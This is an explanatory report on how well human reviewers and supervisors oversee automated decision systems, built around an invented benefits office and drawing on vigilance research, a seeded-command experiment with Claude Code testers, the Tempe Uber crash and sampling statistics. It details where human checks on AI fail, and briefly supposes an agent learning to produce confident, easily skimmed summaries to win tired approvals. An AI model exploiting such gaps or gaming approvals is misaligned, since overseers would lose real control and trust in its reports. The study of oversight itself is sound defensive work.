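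The trial can't show how much of the final drop came from the AI's answers, because in the last block the experimenters also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. The trial also differed from practice, where few systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases and doctors normally have a patient in front of them. One trial doesn't show that deciding first never helps, but an agency shouldn't assume that it helps.

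### Errors that hardly ever occur

The AI was wrong in at least 10% of cases in the heart-sound trial, and in 30% of cases after the opening set in the 2023 mammography experiment. A reviewer whose system errs in 4% of cases will find the errors harder to catch, because people miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made this effect famous. Volunteers searched mock X-rays of luggage, as airport screeners would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed quadrupled. They also spent less time looking.

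The effect can be very large. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about what causes these misses, which matters for the remedy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if given the chance. If so, an "undo" button would solve much of the problem. But Chen and Howe point to later work in which the chance to correct a response helped with easy searches but not with difficult ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested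 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention, which an undo button wouldn't fix either.

All of this evidence comes from studies of people looking for objects in pictures. None of them measured how people review benefits files, which is a different task. Still, the reviewer's situation is similar, because he sees a long run of sound decisions with an occasional bad one and has little reason to expect the next file to be bad.

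If the effect carries over, improving the software can make its reviewer catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. For example, if a vendor halves the system's serious errors from 400 a month to 200, the reviewer sees them half as often and might catch 50% of them instead of 75%. The number of serious errors reaching claimants would then stay at 100 a month.

### Too many prompts

The largest recent measurement of tired reviewing comes from software. In manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle those requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through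 each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. With that many people, chance could shift the figure by about two percentage points either way. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the drop may reflect differences between testers who got through 50 prompts and those who didn't. If reviewing many prompts does lower the catch rate, a caseworker with 54 seconds per file could be affected within the first hour, by his fiftieth case.

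Real users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse. Plans come up less often and concern things users have opinions on, whereas users see dozens or hundreds of commands a day. However, the 39% is an override rate, and some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors caught.

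Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts with automatic checks by default, so it had an interest in a low score for human review. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have looked harder if their own files had been at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made it easier to catch. The 13.6% measures one kind of prompt, so it isn't a reliable estimate of any agency's own catch rate. It does rule out the assumption that a competent person who must click "approve" will usually stop an obvious danger.

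Reviewers with too much work also review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. They were also commenting less on changes with no trace of AI, leaving 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024.

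Yet heavier loads don't always lead to visibly worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. In the tenth month, the number of accepted code changes per developer reached roughly double. The share of changes later reversed fell slightly. Someone who thinks fears about overloaded reviewers are exaggerated could fairly cite this result.

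At the same company, however, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

So we can't credit the steady reversal rate to human reviewers, who were looking at less of the code. The code may have been good, the automated reviewers may have caught the faults, or the faults may still be there. He and colleagues interpret their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversals misses many defects and maintenance problems. A benefits office that counted only the decisions it had reversed would likewise miss the wrong decisions it had left in place.

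### When a reviewer helps

People often perform better with software than without it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a study in which radiologists read mammograms more accurately with AI support. According to Hall (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and the AI raised their AUC by 4%. AUC measures how well a reader's ratings separate cancers from healthy cases across all cut-off points. At the cut-off the radiologists used, the AI didn't significantly change the share of cancers they found or the share of healthy women they cleared. Reading time didn't change significantly either.

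Other results are mixed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that, in a test set with far more cancers than normal, AI support cut the share of cancers found by 7%, raised the share of healthy women cleared by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. This is an improvement only if the gains outweigh the additional missed cancers.

These studies compare a person who has software with a person who doesn't. An agency that could let its software decide alone also needs to compare the software with and without a reviewer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

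The results are given as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI was better. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person reduced accuracy when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

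Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People alone classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

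If that explanation is right, review is most useful while the software is worse than its reviewers, and it may start to do harm once the software is better. The experiments predate today's systems, but better systems would outperform their reviewers more often. The experiments also varied widely, and many used students or online workers rather than professionals.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a more hopeful reanalysis of the same studies, argues that people in most of the experiments were never told whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. There is tentative evidence that people and AI did better together in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The studies weren't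 designed to test feedback, so these results suggest that it helps but don't establish it. If it does help, that is a problem for benefits offices, where a reviewer may never hear what happened to the claimants whose files he approved.

### Why the final decisions hide the system's quality

In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 60% of a weak system's errors, and the office still did better than professionals working alone. Simple algebra covers such cases in general. Let *e* be the system's serious error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *w* the share of the system's sound decisions that he wrongly overrides, turning them into serious errors. This assumes that he corrects every error he catches, and it leaves out trivial edits.

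Errors reach claimants in two ways. The reviewer misses some of the system's errors, which adds e(1 − c), and he spoils some of its sound decisions, which adds (1 − e)w:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

His overrides are the errors he catches plus the sound decisions he spoils:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)w

Suppose the system makes serious errors in 4% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 75% of those errors but makes 1% of the sound decisions seriously wrong. Out of 10,000 renewals, the system gets 400 wrong. The reviewer corrects 300 and misses 100, then makes 96 of the 9,600 sound decisions wrong. The office sends out 196 serious errors, a rate of 1.96%. It narrowly meets the professionals' 2% standard, even though the system alone errs twice as often as they do.

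The second formula shows how widely the system's quality can vary behind a single override rate. Suppose the rate is 3% and the reviewer never spoils a sound decision. The agency's log then shows 300 overrides in a month of 10,000 renewals, which fits all of these offices:

| Catch rate | Serious errors the system made | Serious errors that reached claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 0 |
| 75% | 400 | 100 |
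| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 13.6% | 2,206 | 1,906 |

The system errs in 3% of cases in the first row and 22% in the last. (The 13.6% comes from the coding experiment and only illustrates how far apart the answers can be.)

With *c* and *w* in hand, the agency could work backwards. Rearranging the second formula gives

e = (override rate − w) / (c − w)

In the example with the 4% system, the override rate is 3.96%, and the formula correctly returns 4%. But a small mistake about *w* changes the result considerably, because sound decisions vastly outnumber bad ones. If the agency assumed that its reviewer never overrides a sound decision, it would estimate an error rate of 5.3%. If it assumed that he overrides 2% of them, it would estimate 2.7%.

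The first formula also shows when a reviewer does more harm than good. The reviewer removes ec errors and adds (1 − e)w, and these balance when e = w/(c + w). A reviewer who catches 75% of errors and spoils 1% of sound decisions makes things worse if the system's own error rate is below about 1.3%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, that threshold rises to about 6.8%. This is one possible cause of the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than the human.

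### Repairs and what they cost

The most useful repair is to measure the catch rate by placing seeded cases, which contain known errors, among the real ones and checking whether reviewers find the errors. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Neely (2026) proposes this test for any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard: seed errors, count how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test with one case per person.

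Airports have done this for years. Many countries require software that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must retrain.

The benefits office could do something similar with invented files if it stops the letters from going out. Fifty seeded files a month would add only 0.5% to the workload. If the reviewer caught about 75% of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points either way, and 200 files would halve that margin. Estimating *w* takes far more files. The office would need 1,000 files that it already knows to be sound to measure a 1% rate of spoiled decisions to within about 0.6 percentage points.

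Seeded cases may also make reviewers more alert, if there are enough of them. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 trials. The students found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms, when the researchers added either 50 extra trials that all contained a target, with feedback on each, or a block of 50, half of which contained one. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Seeding stale payroll records may therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a mistaken identity, and it doesn't measure how likely the reviewer is to spot one.

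Methods that help people find rare targets can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven such methods, including having people work in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe then compared seeding with double review, using student-age volunteers and simulated images. When enough images were seeded for targets to appear in 44% of trials, a single observer found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in the ability to tell targets from non-targets, and they advised against a clinical trial. In the benefits office, raising the share of files with errors from 4% to 44% would take more than 7,000 seeded files a month.

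Seeding is therefore a good way to measure reviewers, but using it to improve them takes a lot of resources. Measurement is also better with few seeds, because errors stay about as rare as they normally are. The catch rate measured with many seeds would hold only while the seeding continued.

If the caseworker has to decide every file himself before he sees the proposal, the office loses the time that the software was supposed to save. The heart-sound trial gives no reason to expect fewer errors in return. The practice may still have other benefits. Schlicker and colleagues think it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. The reviewer's first answers also show what he would have decided without the machine, which is valuable for testing the system directly against professionals. An office could get much of the value of that record by hiding the proposal on a random tenth of the files.

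An easier measure is to warn reviewers that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning reduced people's tendency to take on an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. A warning that a caseworker sees 500 times a day is unlikely to have much effect.

Limiting the workload requires more staff. An office that wants reviewers to spend eight minutes on a file instead of four must go from between four and five full-time reviewers to nine. Extra time alone may not be enough, since forced delays did little to help people find rare targets in the laboratory. Shorter sessions more directly address the decline that Anthropic measured, though Anthropic didn't test them. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go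 through without a person. That is sensible, but an office that lets some changes through this way no longer reviews every decision, and it needs other evidence about the ones it doesn't review.

Double review costs the most. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. If the benefits office did the same with reviewers who each catch 75% of errors, wrongly change 1% of correct decisions and make their mistakes independently, serious errors would fall from 196 a month to about 65. The office would pay for 10,000 more reviews, plus about 340 by a third reviewer.

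The third person matters because letting either of two reviewers override the system would result in more wrong decisions than using one reviewer. The two would miss only 25 of the system's errors but would overturn about 191 sound decisions, for a total of about 216 wrong decisions.

Assuming independence is as optimistic here as it is for a panel of experts. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that two searchers tend to miss the same targets, and Becker and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether double reading helps with rare targets. Before paying for a second caseworker, the office could give two caseworkers the same seeded files and count how often the second catches what the first missed.

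## Supervising a system that acts on its own

The benefits office would need nine full-time caseworkers to review every renewal properly. It could save most of that cost by letting the system issue its own decisions and having one supervisor step in when something goes wrong. But the supervisor's job is harder than a reviewer's, because decisions go out without his approval.

The supervisor can save the payment of the claimant whose payroll record is out of date only if he is watching when her case appears and notices something odd about it. He then has to open the file and find her note about the lost job to understand what went wrong, decide whether the note justifies overruling the system, and reverse the decision in time. If decisions take effect at five o'clock and he reaches her note at ten past, he is too late to keep her payment from stopping.

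There are two usual ways to organise this work. In *continuous watching*, the supervisor follows every decision as the system makes it. In *exception handling*, a person sees only the cases the system escalates, either because it scores them as doubtful or because they meet a rule such as "income records conflict".

### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the main problems with continuous watching in industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case it failed. She wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people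 can copy out readings without taking them in.

Understanding the problem also takes time. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have only been standing by lack that understanding when they suddenly have to act, and their skills may have faded from disuse. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average.

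Bainbridge also thought that the monitor had "an impossible task", because a plant installs a computer to make better decisions than the operator can, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. The argument applies less to the benefits office, at least while the supervisor can read a claimant's note that the system ignored.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people take over when an automated system fails. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored rules. Participants' control ranged from doing the task by hand to leaving it to the program. Those who had been relying on automation had a poorer grasp of the situation and took longer to make decisions after the program failed. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively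 receiving information.

The obvious remedy is to automate only part of the task so that the supervisor stays involved, though this gives up part of the saving. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later paper, noted that few studies had examined the degree of automation systematically, and that their results were somewhat mixed. For an office supervisor with hours to act, recovering slowly from an error may matter less than failing to notice it at all, but a supervisor in a moving car may have only a few seconds to respond.

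### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car did all the driving on a mapped route, and the one person on board was there to supervise it. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, a job a second person had done until Uber switched to single operators in autumn 2017.

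The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, each time discarding the record of her earlier movements. For about four seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed the system to hold back hard braking for one second in such situations because it was concerned about false alarms, and the operator got no alert during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

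The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert, but in the emergency she had to notice the danger herself. Even if the system had alerted her as soon as it identified the emergency, she would have had less than half the three seconds she took earlier.

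Bainbridge wrote that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's set-up disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations after the crash, this system alone avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

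The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

Before the crash, plenty of evidence seemed reassuring. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but none involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

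This record showed that the cars could usually get round the route, but not that they could handle a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict that person's path only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The record also didn't show whether anyone was watching the road. On her first loop that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She didn't intervene and nothing happened, so a log of interventions would have looked the same if she had watched the road throughout.

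### Escalating the doubtful cases

Exception handling means the supervisor does not have to watch the system constantly. Typically, the system estimates the chance that each decision is right and escalates cases that fall below a threshold. An agency can set the threshold to match staff capacity, so if its staff can handle 2,000 renewals a month, it escalates the 2,000 with the lowest estimates. This is easy to run, but if a caseworker leaves and the office lowers the threshold to cope, escalations fall as they would if the system had improved.

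Setting the threshold by cost is more defensible. An escalation is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the review:

p × c × L > r

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is seriously wrong, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, *L* is the harm done by such an error and *r* is the cost of a review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a review costs $6, the reviewer catches 75% of errors, and a wrongly stopped payment does $500 of harm. The office should escalate any decision to stop a payment that has more than a 1.6% chance of being wrong. If a wrongful renewal does only $100 of harm, the threshold for renewals is 8%. Both thresholds would be higher if the calculation allowed for sound decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

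The cost method works only if the scores are accurate. About 98% of the decisions that the system scores as 98% likely to be right should be right, and the agency can check this on cases with known answers. The agency can also add rules that override the score, such as one that sends every proposed stop to a person.

### Confident errors

Now suppose the system makes 400 serious errors in 10,000 renewals and escalates 2,000 cases, which contain 240 of those errors. The threshold has worked fairly well, since a fifth of the cases contain three-fifths of the errors. The error rate among escalated cases is 12%. The other 160 errors are among the 8,000 decisions that took effect without anyone looking at them.

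Even if the caseworkers find every error in the escalated pile, they can't tell which of these systems they have:

| Serious errors among the 2,000 escalated cases | Serious errors among the other 8,000 | Overall serious error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 240 | 160 | 4.0% |
| 240 | 800 | 10.4% |

The agency also can't assume that the escalated cases and the rest contain the same kinds of error. Errors in the escalated cases are ones the system gave a low score, while the rest are errors it scored highly, perhaps because the evidence was misleading. For example, an out-of-date payroll record can put a claimant's income clearly over the limit, and the system may then score its decision to stop her payment as almost certainly right. Escalating another thousand borderline cases might still leave hers out. The Tempe car made the same kind of mistake when it predicted that the woman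 would stay out of its path.

The 160 errors among 8,000 decisions make a rate of 2%, the same as the professionals' rate on all renewals. This doesn't prove that the system matches the professionals on the cases it decides alone, because those cases are probably easier. If all 8,000 are simple renewals, the professionals would have got 40 wrong, based on their serious error rate of 0.5% on simple renewals in the earlier example.

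To find the confident errors, someone has to review decisions the system didn't escalate as uncertain, as Texas does with its random tenth of test answers.

### Where the arrangement works well

Exception handling can still be an efficient control. At eight minutes a file, reviewing 2,000 escalated cases a month takes fewer than two full-time caseworkers, instead of the nine needed to review all 10,000 files. If they catch 75% of the errors and introduce serious errors into 1% of the sound decisions, they miss 60 errors and add about 18. Another 160 are in files that nobody reviews, so about 238 serious errors reach claimants. If equally able reviewers checked every file, 196 would. Reviewing only the escalated cases would therefore cut reviewing by four-fifths but let through about 42 more serious errors a month.

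The caseworkers might do better than this, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones, and about one escalated file in eight contains an error, compared with one in 25 overall. If renewals doubled, the office would need about two more caseworkers under this arrangement, compared with another nine under full review.

Live supervision works best for decisions that can be reversed. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that an AI agent should get wider powers only where there is evidence for several safeguards, including failure detection and safe recovery. They also warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control. The benefits office can repay a wrongly stopped benefit, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. It could make stops easier to reverse by delaying them until ten days after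 the letter, so that the claimant could report a mistake herself and the supervisor would have days to act instead of hours.

### Keeping supervisors competent

Exception handling changes what supervisors practise. Bainbridge observed that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. A caseworker who sees only doubtful files loses touch with ordinary ones, which makes it harder to recognise what is unusual. But regular difficult cases also keep the caseworker in practice. Bainbridge thought that operators who dealt with frequent alarms would gain plenty of experience, and that the most successful systems might require the most operator training because operators rarely have to intervene.

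Skill loss may not show at first. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The benefits office could face the same problem when its first supervisors retire. She suggested giving plant operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The office could have its supervisors decide some ordinary renewals each week without the system.

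Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. To supervise an agent, a person has to follow plans, actions and results that appear faster than anyone can properly review them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI also erodes the vigilance, critical thinking and subject knowledge that supervision requires.

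The paper presents no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites comes from people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays. Supervising a system that decides other people's cases is a different job, so that evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

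Their warning about training is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on permanent damage to anyone's skills. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, approvals from tired people can train an agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the vendor retrained the system on every decision the supervisor left alone, since each payroll error he missed would become an example of a correct decision.

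### When an intervention count is informative

Suppose the supervisor reverses 33 decisions in a month. To estimate the system's error rate from this, the agency needs to know how many decisions he examined and how he chose them. If he chose files that looked odd, the share he reversed can't be applied to the rest.

If he opened 1,000 files at random, his reversals can be used to estimate the error rate. Say a panel agrees with 30 of them, and seeded cases show that he catches 75% of errors. The 1,000 files then contained about 40 serious errors, a rate of 4%. Even if the catch rate is exact, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 2.5% to 5.5%.

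The count of interventions will be too low if the supervisor lacked the time or authority to intervene. Comparisons between months require a similar mix of cases and the same escalation rule. The total should count situations in which the system might need help. For the Tempe car, the number of encounters with people crossing away from crosswalks would have been more informative than the number of trips.

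A declining count of disagreements is especially easy to misread. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, and whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Either pattern could mean that attention is fading. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without supervising any better. For example, a supervisor who knows his reviews are timed can leave files open for longer.

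Planting errors for the supervisor to catch tests attention more directly, though Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system. Using only a few test cases a month, and telling the supervisor about each one afterwards, should carry less of that risk.

Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching the road, even though it could hardly have tested them by placing pedestrians in front of the car. The Tempe car already had a camera facing the operator, and the recording showed that she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Supervisors rarely reviewed such videos. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

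## Checking a sample of finished decisions

When the benefits office escalates only its doubtful renewals, about 8,000 decisions a month take effect without anyone reading the file. The cheapest way to learn how many of them are wrong is to check a sample afterwards. A well-run spot check of a few hundred files can estimate the error rate across all 10,000 renewals. The estimate's reliability depends on how the office picks the files, how many it picks and how good its checkers are.

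### The procedure

In the invented benefits office, the steps would run in this order:

1. Define the population, such as every renewal decided in March. The office should take the list from its payment records rather than the software's log, so that the sample can include decisions missing from the log.
2. Draw the sample with random numbers after the month has ended, so that nobody can take extra care over the chosen files.
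3. Hide the system's decision from the checker, who should see only the evidence available on the day.
4. Have the checker decide the case and write down his reasons, and only then compare his decision with the system's.
5. Send every disagreement to a panel without revealing which answer came from the software. Add a random sample of the cases on which both agreed.
6. Estimate the serious error rate, with a range that allows for chance.
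7. Repair the wrong decisions, look for other files with the same fault, and compare the estimate with a limit the office set before it started.

To hide the decision from the checker, someone else first has to remove any later letters in the file that might reveal it.

If the sample turns up too many errors, the office must decide whether to reopen every file. British hospitals faced this choice in the 1990s, after laboratories screening for cervical cancer had missed abnormal cells on smear slides. Turner, Brennan and Dixon (1999), in *Final Report to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme*, modelled the cost of rechecking 10,000 slides. Finding each additional moderate or severe abnormality cost £332 if the error rate was 2%, but more than £12,000 if it was 0.05%. They also warned that a small first sample leaves the number of missed cases extremely uncertain. An office that relied on such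 a sample could easily make the wrong decision about a full review.

### "Occasional" checks

Some organisations promise only "occasional" checks, which can mean that staff pick whichever files are convenient. A manager with a free half hour will tend to open short files. Complaints will lead him to wrongful stops but rarely to wrongful renewals, because people seldom complain when they are wrongly paid. If he opens the decisions that the software scored as doubtful, he will miss errors in those it scored as reliable, such as errors caused by outdated payroll records. Any of these checks may find errors worth repairing, but he can't use the results to estimate the error rate for all 10,000 files.

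In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), rechecking a random 10% of negative cervical smear slides gave a false-negative fraction of 3%. Rechecking every negative slide from clinics with many abnormal results, plus 5% of the negatives from other clinics, gave 5.9%. The targeted method is better for finding women who need treatment, but a laboratory that published 5.9% as its overall figure would make its false-negative fraction look almost twice as high as the random sample suggests.

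*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), from the US public health agency CDC, makes the same distinction. Focused review can identify a weak employee or a bad practice, but only random rescreening can give a laboratory's false-negative rate or support a comparison between laboratories.

### Looking harder at risky files

The office can check risky files more heavily and still estimate the overall rate, as long as it knows each file's chance of selection. In stratified sampling, it divides the population into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the system stopped 1,000 payments in March and renewed 9,000, and the office checks 300 of each:

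| Decision | Number in the month | Files checked | Serious errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1,000 | 300 | 66 (22%) | 220 |
| Renew | 9,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 72 | 400 |

The checkers found errors in 72 of 600 files, or 12%, but this overstates the system's error rate because they deliberately checked a larger share of stops than of renewals. Each stop they checked represents about 3.3 stops in the month, and each renewal represents 30. Weighting the results this way gives an estimated 400 errors for the month, or 4% of decisions.

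Allowing for chance, the true overall error rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 5.5%, which is no more precise than a simple random sample of 600 would give. However, the office now knows the error rate for stops to within about 5 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample would have included only about 60 stops and left a margin of about 10 points.

Risk-weighted sampling gives each file its own chance of selection, perhaps based on the software's confidence score. An error found in a file that had a one in 50 chance counts as 50 errors in the estimate. Known risks can also be a good basis for setting these chances. *Cost effectiveness of rescreening cervicovaginal smears* (Raab, 1999) reports high-grade abnormalities in 0.40% of rescreened smears from women with a history of cervical disease and in 0.04% from women without one. But every file needs some chance of selection,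 because weighting can't account for errors in high-confidence decisions if the office never checks any of them.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a checker opens *n* random files and finds no serious errors. If the system's true serious error rate is *e*, each file has a chance of 1 − e of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

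(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a simpler approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *e* the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, so ne ≈ 3, or e ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

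| Files checked, with no serious errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 78% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

A clean sample of 25 files is compatible with a system that gets one decision in nine seriously wrong. A system that errs in 4% of cases would produce such a sample about 36% of the time. Smaller samples are even more likely to be clean, so an office that wants a good result has an incentive to check few files.

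To show that a system's rate of serious errors is below the professionals' 2%, the office must check 149 files and find none. But a single error fails this test, so a system with a true rate of 1%, half that of the professionals, would pass only about 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows some errors is fairer to good systems. If the office checks 1,000 files and accepts up to 12 serious errors, the 1% system passes about 79% of the time, while a system at 2% passes less than 5% of the time.

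The 200 files a month in the earlier example are too few for this purpose. A system that errs in 4% of cases would typically produce eight errors in 200 files, and the plausible range for its error rate would be about 2% to 8%. Combining six months of samples would narrow that range to about 3% to 5%, if neither the software nor the kinds of cases had changed.

Almost any spot check will miss rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the office would have to check about 30,000 decisions, which is every decision it makes in three months. If the harm is grave, such as stopping the income of someone on life support at home, the office needs a rule that prevents it or a targeted search for it.

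Some statisticians object to how people use these upper limits. The chance that the true rate is below a 95% limit of 1.2% depends partly on what the office already knew, so it isn't necessarily 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge in the calculation and warns that cautious limits can backfire in later decisions: "It is better to be candid than conservative". An office that knows the same software erred in 4% of cases elsewhere shouldn't treat 25 clean files as its only evidence. But a vendor and a claimants' group may start from very different beliefs, so the office should also publish the raw counts.

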